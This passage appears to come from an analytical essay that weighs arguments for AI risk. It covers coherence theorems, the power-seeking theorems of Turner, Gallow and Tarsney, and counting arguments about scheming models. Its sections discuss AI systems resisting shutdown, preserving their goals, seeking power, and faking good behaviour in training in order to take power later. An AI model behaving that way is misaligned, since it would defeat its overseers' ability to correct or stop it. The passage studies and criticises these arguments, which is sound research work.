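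Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that agents with gaps will have trouble keeping their preferences transitive. Doody relies on the principle that if one option never does worse than another, an agent should not prefer the other. A case with three tickets for the same coin toss illustrates the conflict:

- The bonus ticket pays the egg on heads and the album on tails, plus a dollar either way.
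- The plain ticket pays the same prizes without the dollar.
- The reversed ticket pays the album on heads and the egg on tails, minus a dollar either way.

The agent prefers the bonus ticket to the plain one. It also prefers the plain ticket to the reversed one, which offers the same chances of the same prizes but costs a dollar. By transitivity, it should prefer the bonus ticket to the reversed one. But if the coin lands heads, the bonus ticket gives the egg plus a dollar and the reversed ticket gives the album minus a dollar, and a difference of two dollars may be too small to make the agent prefer the egg. The same is true of the album if the coin lands tails. By the agent's own standards, then, the reversed ticket never gives a worse result, so the principle rules out preferring the bonus ticket.

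An agent with gaps must therefore give up either the principle or transitivity. Giving up transitivity exposes it to money pumps again, but it could instead give up the principle and judge tickets by their overall chances. Doody's argument makes Thornley's way out harder to accept but does not rule it out.

### Why a non-maximiser might stay one

Even an agent that is open to exploitation may have good reasons not to change. In *AI prediction case study 5*, an online version of part of their 2014 paper, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh give four:

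- Limits on computation: no real agent can work out the expected utility of every action, so it would get only part of the benefit of maximising.
- The risk of losing values: a maximiser will sacrifice anything outside its utility function for the smallest gain in expected utility. An agent that left out something it cared about could lose it for good.
- Little exploitation in practice: people buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they rarely lose money again and again through blatant exploitation.
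- Social equilibria: a group of agents might all agree not to become maximisers, for the sake of group cohesion.

Limits on computation seem the least serious obstacle, because an agent could still approximate a maximiser. The risk of losing values is more serious, because the theory itself predicts that agents will try to preserve their goals. If they do, they have a reason to refuse to become maximisers when the change might drop some of those goals. For example, an agent with circular preferences cannot become a maximiser without giving up at least one of them.

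Whether the change is worth it depends on how much the agent is losing to traders who exploit it. To do so, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, have the right goods and want to take advantage. A single superintelligence that outclassed everyone else would meet few such traders. Exploitation therefore gives an agent the least reason to change in the case where Miller and colleagues expect an AI's goals to be most stable.

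Competition does not always remove exploitable preferences either. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three plans A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Boards have survived fierce competition anyway, presumably because these cycles seldom do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

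### A description that fits any behaviour

Suppose that advanced agents did satisfy all four axioms. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) argued that this alone would not help anyone predict what they would do. Take any agent and list what it does in every possible situation, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. Then define a utility function U:

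U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at every step and no other behaviour could earn more, so it maximises U. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, and so does the agent that paid 3 coins to get back to A. Nobody would expect the twitching robot to gather resources, and there is no particular way to exploit it. Shah thought it could even be intelligent, if some part of it predicted the world accurately without affecting how it twitched.

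If a utility function can cover anything, including whole histories, then every AI has one, and nothing follows about its behaviour. Much more follows if utilities attach only to states of the world, such as the number of paperclips that exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an AI's preferences take this form.

Shah allowed that people might build goal-directed agents, but treated this as a separate claim that depends on facts about the builders. Shah also expected an AI with an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals in most cases, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. Armstrong and colleagues similarly thought that general claims about maximisers hold only for those with relatively simple goals. They found it fairly reasonable to assume such goals, since most goals people imagine for AIs are much simpler than human morality.

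### The pressure towards consistency

Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, but making predictions requires judging what is probable. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, even if the agent's actual preferences conflict with one another.

Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $1 a week more than at the start and can go only in the evenings. If the program wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, it is doing badly by its own standards and has a reason to change, though it may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

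The pressure can work in three ways. An agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it or select a more consistent one, or more consistent rivals may outcompete it. *Optimized agent appears coherent*, another version of Yudkowsky's article, gives the example of programmers who don't want their AI to spend money on circular taxi rides.

Grace guesses that correcting an agent's inconsistencies would usually change its preferences only slightly. An AI that was inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth 10 blue balls or 15 would be more likely to settle on 12 than to come to strongly want one elaborate sequence of trades. It would then pursue much the same things with less waste, and so would look more goal-directed.

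Grace is probably right about the direction of the pressure, but admits that nobody knows how strong it is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. It is also unclear whether the argument applies to a system that has nothing like preferences.

To predict confidently what a superintelligent AI would want, we would need evidence that AIs lose their exploitable inconsistencies as they become more capable, including in situations unlike their training. Measurements of consistency in current models' preferences are relevant to this. We would also need evidence that the resulting preferences are about the state of the world, because training might instead produce a consistent rule-follower, such as an AI that never lies and never spends money without permission. If such an AI would be as likely as a paperclip maximiser to pass a money-pump test, a pass wouldn't help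 us tell which of the two we had.

Rewarding an AI for results pushes it more directly towards caring about results. This is a better reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it depends on how the AI is trained, and the theorem adds little to it.

### How far to discount the predictions

Doubt that a capable agent must maximise expected utility should lower our confidence in a prediction only to the extent that the prediction depends on that assumption. A chess-playing robot could have incomplete and circular preferences and still see that it cannot win while it is switched off, so our confidence in Goal Realization should fall very little. Our confidence in Goal Pursuit should fall somewhat more, because an agent with incomplete preferences might often have no settled preference for more power. Our confidence in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit should fall the most, because the usual argument for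 it involves an agent that gives up everything else for ever smaller gains.

Suppose someone is 50% sure that a superintelligence would maximise something about the state of the world. If it would, they give Goal Pursuit 80% and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit 30%. If it would not, they give them 40% and 2%. (These figures are again invented.) Their overall credences should be:

- Goal Pursuit: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60
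- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16

Someone who gives the assumption a 50% chance should have a credence in Goal Pursuit a quarter lower, and in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit almost half lower, than someone who takes the assumption for granted. The theorem and the money pumps do not justify raising that 50% to anything close to 100%. They give some reason to expect more capable agents to be more consistent, but an agent can be consistent without maximising anything about the state of the world.

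## Theorems on whether most goals favour seeking power

If a superintelligence does care about the state of the world, whether it would seek power depends on which states it prefers. Bostrom argued that power would help with a wide range of the goals it could have. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim, which requires them to define power, describe the agent's situation and decide how to count goals. Critics dispute these choices and what the results imply about AIs that people might actually build, but rarely the proofs themselves.

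### Turner and colleagues' model

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known results in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), published in 2021 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action takes it to another state, which may depend partly on chance. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects each time it is in that state. A discount rate between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards.

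The model assigns rewards to states, and this builds in the assumption that the agent cares about the state of the world. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not establish that assumption.

Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, R is a reward function and V(s) is the total reward an optimal policy for R would earn starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot change which state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

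Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever earns 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one earns 2/3 on average, and one with nine to choose from earns 9/10. Power in this sense means having a choice of futures, which doesn't have to involve control over anybody.

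The word "most" also has a special meaning. Any reward function can be turned into others by shuffling the same rewards among the states. Going right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, going right is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as going left.

The proof pairs up reward functions. Suppose that the right-hand part of the environment contains a copy of the left-hand part, so that anything the agent could do on the left has a counterpart on the right. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes going right better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left.

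Turner and colleagues needed weaker conditions for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run. They proved that such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state where it would stay for ever, because it usually has other places to end up. Shutdown is normally one such state, so the agent tends to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states would lead an optimal player to avoid the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

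These definitions do not guarantee that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go north, to a place with access to three end states, or north-east, to a place with access to only two of them. With the same random rewards as before, the northern place has power 3/4 and the other has 2/3. But north is the longer route to the two shared end states, so going north is optimal only when the third is the best, which happens a third of the time.

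### One shutdown state or ninety-one

The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown depends on how many end states the agent can choose from and how rewards are assigned to them. In a simple example, an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it can choose shutdown or any of nine other end states. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the ten states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best 10% of the time, and the agent avoids it the other 90%.

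Counting the possible assignments of rewards to states gives the same answer. Ten different rewards can be assigned to ten states in 3,628,800 ways, and whatever the rewards' values, shutdown gets the highest in 362,880 of them, or one in ten.

Suppose shutdown is described in more detail, so that the agent can choose among 91 slightly different ways of being shut down, each a separate state with its own random reward. The other nine states stay as they were. There are now 100 end states, and some form of shutdown is best 91% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, the agent would now usually welcome shutdown instead of resisting it.

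Thorstad bases an objection on the Dreamland Problem, in which a large network of states, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely within it but can never leave, and it can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

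If a defender of the theorem accepts this, the danger has an easy fix, since designers could teach their AIs about Dreamland. Alternatively, the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has sympathy for this reply but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If 91 states can count as one because the agent does not care about the differences, we cannot count states until we know what the agent cares about.

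The reply is surely right about a paperclip maximiser, which would see no paperclips in Dreamland. Most of the goals that worry people concern the outside world, and for those goals a machine that counts sheep is nearly equivalent to one that is switched off. So the objection shows that the 90% came from a choice about how to describe the options, and that defending this choice takes some knowledge of the agent's goals. It does not show that real agents would accept shutdown.

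### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of premise shifting. Their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs the premise of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Resistance to shutdown matters mainly at a later stage of that argument, where it explains why we might fail to switch off an AI that was trying to take over. It does not show that the AI would try to take over.

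Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that give enough weight to the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad finds no argument in the paper that establishes this. Disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. Power in the model is the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

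An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, does deal with resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the same critique, describes their model, which divides the universe into regions. An agent moves resources between regions and adds up how much it values the state of each. Roughly, it does not mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to do so if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. This comes closer to the feared behaviour, but only for an agent that is indifferent to the region where people live, and we don't know whether a real AI would be.

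### What shuffled goals reveal about an actual agent

Thorstad doubts that the votes are much evidence of what any particular agent will do, because an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The votes would be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled versions, but the model doesn't cover how agents acquire their goals.

Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives someone who would rather rob her, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding more crimes to the list does not make this more likely. If blackmail is valued at −150 and murder at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values to the four acts make some crime the best option, but this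 does not mean that Thorstad has a 75% chance of being a criminal.

The 2024 version raises a similar objection, that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, while we want to know what AIs will do given the choices designers actually make. A result that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should exercise some judgement.

Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that some versions of a reward function are more likely to be used than others and that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", although they thought it might be hard to find versions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner later became much more critical. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the results, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant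 to alignment". He mainly objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Rewards change a system during training, and the trained system need not want rewards or whatever the reward function measures.

### Agents that do not maximise

The original theorems apply only to optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. This condition concerns decision procedures with settings that someone can change, such as a utility function or the rewards used in training. Suppose that for every setting that leads a procedure to choose from a small group of outcomes, n others lead it to choose from a larger group, and that no two settings share any of these n. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger group as to the smaller one.

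One Pac-Man example has three possible outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that maximises value dies in the two assignments where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four, so twice as many assignments lead to survival as to death.

The same reasoning covers a program that tries out actions, learns roughly how much reward each brings and picks the one that seems best. It does not cover a program that always does the same thing, or a learning method too weak for a change in rewards to redirect it. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change to the rewards for collecting items could make it leave. A method that explores better will stay for a key if keys bring more reward than swords, and will leave to fetch a sword if someone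 swaps the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect and so will more often produce agents that seek power.

With this extension, the theorems can apply even if a superintelligence wouldn't maximise expected utility. However, the extended theorem also covers an agent that ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random. In the Pac-Man example, this agent survives two times out of three only because two of the three outcomes involve survival. "Tends to seek power" here means little more than "usually ends up in the larger group of outcomes". The critics' main complaint also remains, because the theorem counts possible settings regardless of which ones developers would choose.

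### Gallow's three biases

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow started from ignorance about a superintelligence's desires. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposed that an agent's desires give a number to every way the world could be, and made three assumptions about an observer who knows nothing about those desires:

- The observer expects the same number, on average, for every possible world.
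- The observer thinks any given distance above that average is as likely as the same distance below it.
- Learning the number for one world would not help the observer guess the number for another.

The description of a world includes what the agent chose, so the agent may care about the choice itself as well as its results.

Under these assumptions, the observer can't predict a single choice between two options, such as seizing a power station or watering a plant, because the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two options, there are still limits on what the observer can rule out. Each option has at least a 25% chance of being picked if there are three, and at least a 12.5% chance if there are four.

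Gallow did find three biases. One favours options that leave less to chance, if the numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The value of a gamble is an average over several possible worlds, so it is rarely very high or very low. An option with a definite result has an extreme value more often, so when there are three or more options, it is more often the best, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's example with three options, the one that leaves least to chance is best about 38% of the time, and the one that leaves most to chance is best about 29% of the time.

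Another bias favours keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between two prizes. If it changes its desires now, it will certainly take the first prize. If it keeps them, it can take whichever prize it currently prefers. Keeping its desires therefore gives it the better of two possible worlds, while changing them gives it a single third world, in which it has new desires and the first prize. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, the agent will keep its desires two times out of three.

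The last bias favours options that allow more choices later. For example, an agent might be offered ten prizes, one a day, and each day have to either take the prize and stop or wait for the next one. If the prizes' values come from the same distribution, the agent will take the first only 10% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the shutdown case.

Gallow argues that only one of these biases, towards preserving desires, really matches Bostrom's list. A bias towards later choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans start with playing than with stopping, so an agent with random desires that makes a plan and sticks to it would probably play. An agent that reconsidered at every step would be less inclined to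 play, but Gallow does not think it would always choose safety. Improving its own intelligence might leave more to chance, since the agent could not know what it would choose afterwards.

Gallow also doubts that these biases would make an AI likely to wipe out humanity. A world without people might offer fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on us. A plan to exterminate humans would depend on how they fought back, so it might leave a lot to chance. An AI that wanted to keep its desires might see humans as a threat to those desires, but humans could also help it get what it wanted. A bias can also make an option more likely than the alternatives without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anybody says either.

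Gallow concluded that the biases support Bostrom's view only weakly. They give some reason to worry but do not show that catastrophe is the default outcome. Finding out whether it is would require empirical work on what future AIs will want.

This pessimism about prediction depends partly on the assumption that an observer learns nothing about one world from another. Suppose two worlds each contain a trillion paperclips and differ only in which button the agent pressed to make them. Under Gallow's assumptions, an agent that loves one of these worlds is as likely as not to value the other below average. An agent that valued them so differently would not be a paperclip maximiser. If an AI cares mainly about results, its instrumental reasons should be easier to predict than Gallow allows. Gallow replies that agents can care about how they spend their time. An AI that loves calculating the digits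 of pi might not want to take a break to seize resources. That is possible, but how much an AI would care about such things is again a question about its goals.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney tried to keep what is right in the idea while assuming less about goals and situations. In this model, an agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes. The agent's position at any point can therefore be described by the set of lotteries it can still obtain, and it has more power when that set is larger.

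Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility and picks at random when options tie. Its utilities come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- Symmetry: any assignment of utilities is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes.
- Regularity: the distribution does not rule out any range of utility functions in advance.
- Non-uniformity: the agent almost certainly does not value every outcome equally.

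The distribution can otherwise be anything. In particular, the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

Tarsney examined four of the ways in which one set of lotteries can be larger than another. The table shows what Tarsney proved about a random agent that has to choose between position A and a less powerful position B.

| Kind of power | When A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
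|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| Interiority | A also offers every lottery close to any of B's, in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

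The result for inclusion holds because the agent could get anything from A that it could get from B, and some agents will want one of A's extra lotteries. The rest are indifferent and choose at random. With interiority, no agent is indifferent, because whatever lottery an agent likes best in B, A offers one that moves a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

Relabelling allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the results. Suppose that B offers a single lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. A offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, with chances of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, B's lottery becomes one of A's, so A has more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will choose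 B, and one with the opposite preference will choose A. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make an agent more likely to choose A.

Permuted interiority gives A an advantage. In Tarsney's example, A is a free choice between outcomes 1 and 2, and B is a coin toss between outcomes 3 and 4. An agent that prefers both 3 and 4 to either 1 or 2 will take the coin toss. But if each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the agent will prefer the free choice about 71% of the time.

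Some of this may seem too obvious to be worth proving. Gallow notes that if "power" means the ability to pursue your goals without giving anything up, it must be useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the theorems also show that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. If interiority holds, every agent that cares about anything will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk.

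The theorems also cover some familiar instrumental goals, namely survival, information and resources. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could usually have obtained by staying alive and doing nothing. An agent can always ignore free information, so gaining it takes away no options. Resources such as money and energy serve so many ends that they may widen an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

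A more serious limitation is that these rankings seldom apply to real choices. For almost any two actions, each rules out something the other would leave open, so neither set of options includes the other.

### Why no complete ranking is possible

Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank all positions so that, between any two, a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher one.

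An agent facing four possible outcomes could have one of two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. Which ability gives the agent more power depends on how many of the four outcomes would satisfy it.

| Agent | Expected utility if it removes an outcome | Expected utility if it boosts an outcome |
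|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is satisfied with every outcome but one removes that outcome, which guarantees success, while an agent that is satisfied with only one outcome makes that outcome more likely.

In general, if the four utilities in rising order are a, b, c and d, removing the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (b + c + d)/3, and boosting the best gives (a + b + c + 3d)/6. The first is larger exactly when b + c is greater than a + d, which means that the average of the two middle utilities is closer to the best than to the worst. The symmetry condition does not determine which option the agent prefers, because shuffling utilities among the outcomes leaves a, b, c and d unchanged. If the utilities are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is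 equally likely, the agent will choose each option half the time.

Boosting should rank above removal for a population of agents that are nearly all hard to please, and below it for one whose agents are nearly all easily pleased, so no single ranking, including a tie, is right for both. (A population made up entirely of one type would break the regularity condition, but Tarsney shows that populations arbitrarily close to that satisfy it.) To predict such a choice, we need to know something about the agent's goals beyond the fact that it has some.

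### When near-absolute power is within reach

These difficulties shrink as the available power grows. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent, whatever its goals, could expect to do better than that. In the four-outcome case, absolute power gives both agents a utility of 1.

It also changes how much risk an agent would accept. Suppose that an agent can either boost one outcome or gamble on gaining absolute power, and that a failed gamble would leave it with an outcome worth 0. Both agents would take the power if there were no risk. The hard-to-please agent can expect only 1/2 from boosting, so it will gamble if the chance of failure is below 50%. The easily pleased agent can expect 5/6 from boosting, so it will gamble only if the chance of failure is below about 17%.

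Real agents could never be quite certain of anything, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. Suppose it lets an agent give any one outcome a probability of 97%, leaving 1% for each of the other three. It is then worth 0.97 to the hard-to-please agent and 0.99 to the easily pleased one. Yet if the easily pleased agent could rule out its one bad outcome, it would get 1 and have no reason to seek more power. On Tarsney's account, near-absolute power should therefore tempt most maximisers unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it.

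How much we can predict from the theorems therefore depends on the kind of world a superintelligence would live in. If it could outclass everyone else, it might have a realistic chance of near-absolute power, and most goals would give it reason to seek that power. If it were one of many powerful agents, seeking power would be risky and would rule out other things it might want, as it does for people who value a quiet private life. We could then predict much less from the theorems. The first case is also the one in which Miller and colleagues expect an AI's goals to be most stable.

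### What follows, and what has to come from elsewhere

Together, the theorems support the prediction that an agent will choose an option that strictly widens what it can bring about more often than one that narrows it. This assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, and that we know so little about its goals that we should treat every outcome alike. Near-absolute power should appeal to nearly all such agents if getting it requires little enough sacrifice. This is good support for Goal Realization and some support for Goal Pursuit.

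Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a further step, from gaining power to taking it from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each give way to anyone who asked for different toppings. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any power. When agents want different things and will not give way, Tarsney expects one agent's power to come partly at the expense of others. But Tarsney did not prove when this happens, and Turner and colleagues said they did not yet formally understand it.

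The theorems also leave open whether the goals of real AIs would resemble random ones. Tarsney explicitly does not argue that they would. Real AIs might predictably have values that make them reluctant to seek power, or values that would make their power harmless. Some might dislike seeking power in itself. If we knew nothing about an agent, such a dislike would be no more likely than a liking for power, so the two might roughly cancel out. But developers who trained an AI to avoid taking power would make the dislike more likely.

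The premise that an AI's goals are random makes a large difference to the numbers. In the case with one shutdown state and nine others, an agent with random goals resists shutdown 90% of the time. Suppose instead that developers succeed four times out of five (an invented rate) in giving an AI a goal that makes it accept shutdown, and that its goals are random when they fail. The chance of resistance then falls to 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. It would be lower if failed attempts tended to produce goals close to the intended ones, and higher if they tended to produce goals that reward staying on. The theorems provide the 90%, given one way of describing the options, but the other figures depend on how developers train the AI and how that training affects its goals.

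## Arguments from how AI systems are trained

The theorems about power assume that an AI's goals are drawn at random, but a real AI gets its goals from training. Someone who understood training well enough could say which of the possible goals are likely.

Today's leading AI systems begin as large neural networks that learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or another model that imitates human judgements. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

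Training usually scores only what a model does, so goals that lead to the same behaviour earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Until the coin was moved, nobody could tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin or just running to the right.

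A coding assistant that wants to help users, one that wants high scores, and one that wants to be released so that it can carry out its own plans might all write the same correct program. Good behaviour in training is about equally probable under each of these hypotheses, so it provides little evidence about which one is true.

Reward-seeking means acting in order to score well with whatever grades the model, regardless of what its users or developers want. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning a high score through behaviour the designers did not intend. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it cannot be seeking reward because it has no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model that decides not to cheat on a test only because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward, even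 though it behaves exactly as its designers hoped.

### Carlsmith's counting argument

A counting argument says that an AI will probably have a certain kind of goal because most possible goals that fit its training are of that kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the best-known example in a long report on "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The argument in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) runs roughly as follows:

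1. To score well without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing what its developers intend or getting a high score.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips or something else, it has a reason to behave well until it has more power.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

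Carlsmith relied more on a looser version, which says that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Both versions build on instrumental convergence, because it makes so many different long-term goals lead to the same good behaviour in training.

Carlsmith put the probability that a model would scheme at about 25%, meaning that it would perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for getting power for itself or other AIs. The estimate applies to a model that is coherently goal-directed, understands its own situation, is somewhat better than humans at most things, and has been trained by pretraining and human feedback on long, varied real-world tasks.

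This figure applies only if advanced AI meets the conditions, though people sometimes quote it as the overall chance that AI will turn out badly. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the conditions will be met would put the risk from this route at only 15%. But the figure leaves out some dangerous systems. A model that wants only a high score might fake good behaviour to get it, and a model that never thinks about its training could still end up wanting power.

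### The principle of indifference

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The rule gives contradictory answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 cm, and we know nothing else about them. The chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a centimetre is 1/2 if we treat all side lengths as equally likely, but 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely.

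- If all side lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2.
- If all face areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4, because the area must be below 0.25 square centimetres.
- If all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

Goals are at least as hard to count, because wanting paperclips could count as one goal or as a million goals, each for a different size of clip. Thorstad's Dreamland Problem showed that the theorems about shutdown have the same weakness.

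Belrose and Pope also pointed out that an argument of the same form would imply that neural networks never generalise. There are vastly more networks that merely memorise their training data than networks that generalise, because a memorising network can give any answer to new questions, while a generalising one must answer them correctly. By counting, we should therefore expect training to produce a network that memorises. In practice, networks generalise well enough for people to use them every day.

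Belrose and Pope also doubt that AIs have inner goals to count. The counting argument depends on the idea that an AI's behaviour comes from an inner goal that could have been replaced with another. They think it more likely that training shapes behaviour directly, and that people attribute goals to the AI afterwards to make sense of what it does.

Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares this reasoning to a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, note that hardly any work, and conclude that a working protein could not have arisen by chance. The calculation leaves out natural selection, which does not draw sequences at random, just as training does not draw goals at random.

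These objections seem to rule out getting a probability from counting alone. Schemers could still be likely, since an unreliable method can lead to a true conclusion.

### Counting again, with weights for simplicity

One reply from defenders of counting arguments is that the looser version doesn't need equal probabilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* states the general form with a similar qualification: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". This is reasonable, but the argument then depends mostly on whether there is such a reason. Developers are trying hard to produce a Y, and people disagree about how strong a reason that is.

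Another reply is that memorising was a real problem until engineers found techniques to prevent it, so someone who knew only the counting argument in advance would have been right to worry. If so, we may be in the same position with scheming, but without the techniques to prevent it yet. This reply has some force, but networks large enough to memorise random answers often generalise from real data without much special help, so the techniques can't be the whole explanation.

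One reply keeps the argument but weights the candidates by simplicity. It treats each candidate as a computer program and halves the candidate's weight for every extra bit (a single 0 or 1) the program needs. For example, a network might learn from 1,000 yes-or-no questions and later face 50 new ones. A general rule that answers all 1,050 correctly could take 100 bits, while a table of memorised answers would take one bit per answer, or 1,050 bits.

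About a quadrillion tables (2^50) get all the training questions right, and only one of them also gets all the new questions right. Plain counting therefore makes failure on the new questions almost certain. With weights, the result is very different:

- the general rule: 2^−100
- all the tables together: 2^50 × 2^−1050 = 2^−1000

Weighted by simplicity, the general rule outweighs all the tables together by a factor of 2^900. This weighting gives the right answer in the case that plain counting gets wrong, so Belrose and Pope's comparison does not refute the simplicity-weighted argument.

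But the new version supports the conclusion about schemers much less definitely, because the result depends on the lengths of the goals in bits, which nobody knows how to measure. Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits, and there are 1,024 (2^10) possible scheming goals. If each scheming goal takes 45 bits, together they weigh 2^−35, and the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of scheming. If each takes 55 bits, they weigh 2^−45, and the odds are 32 to 1 against.

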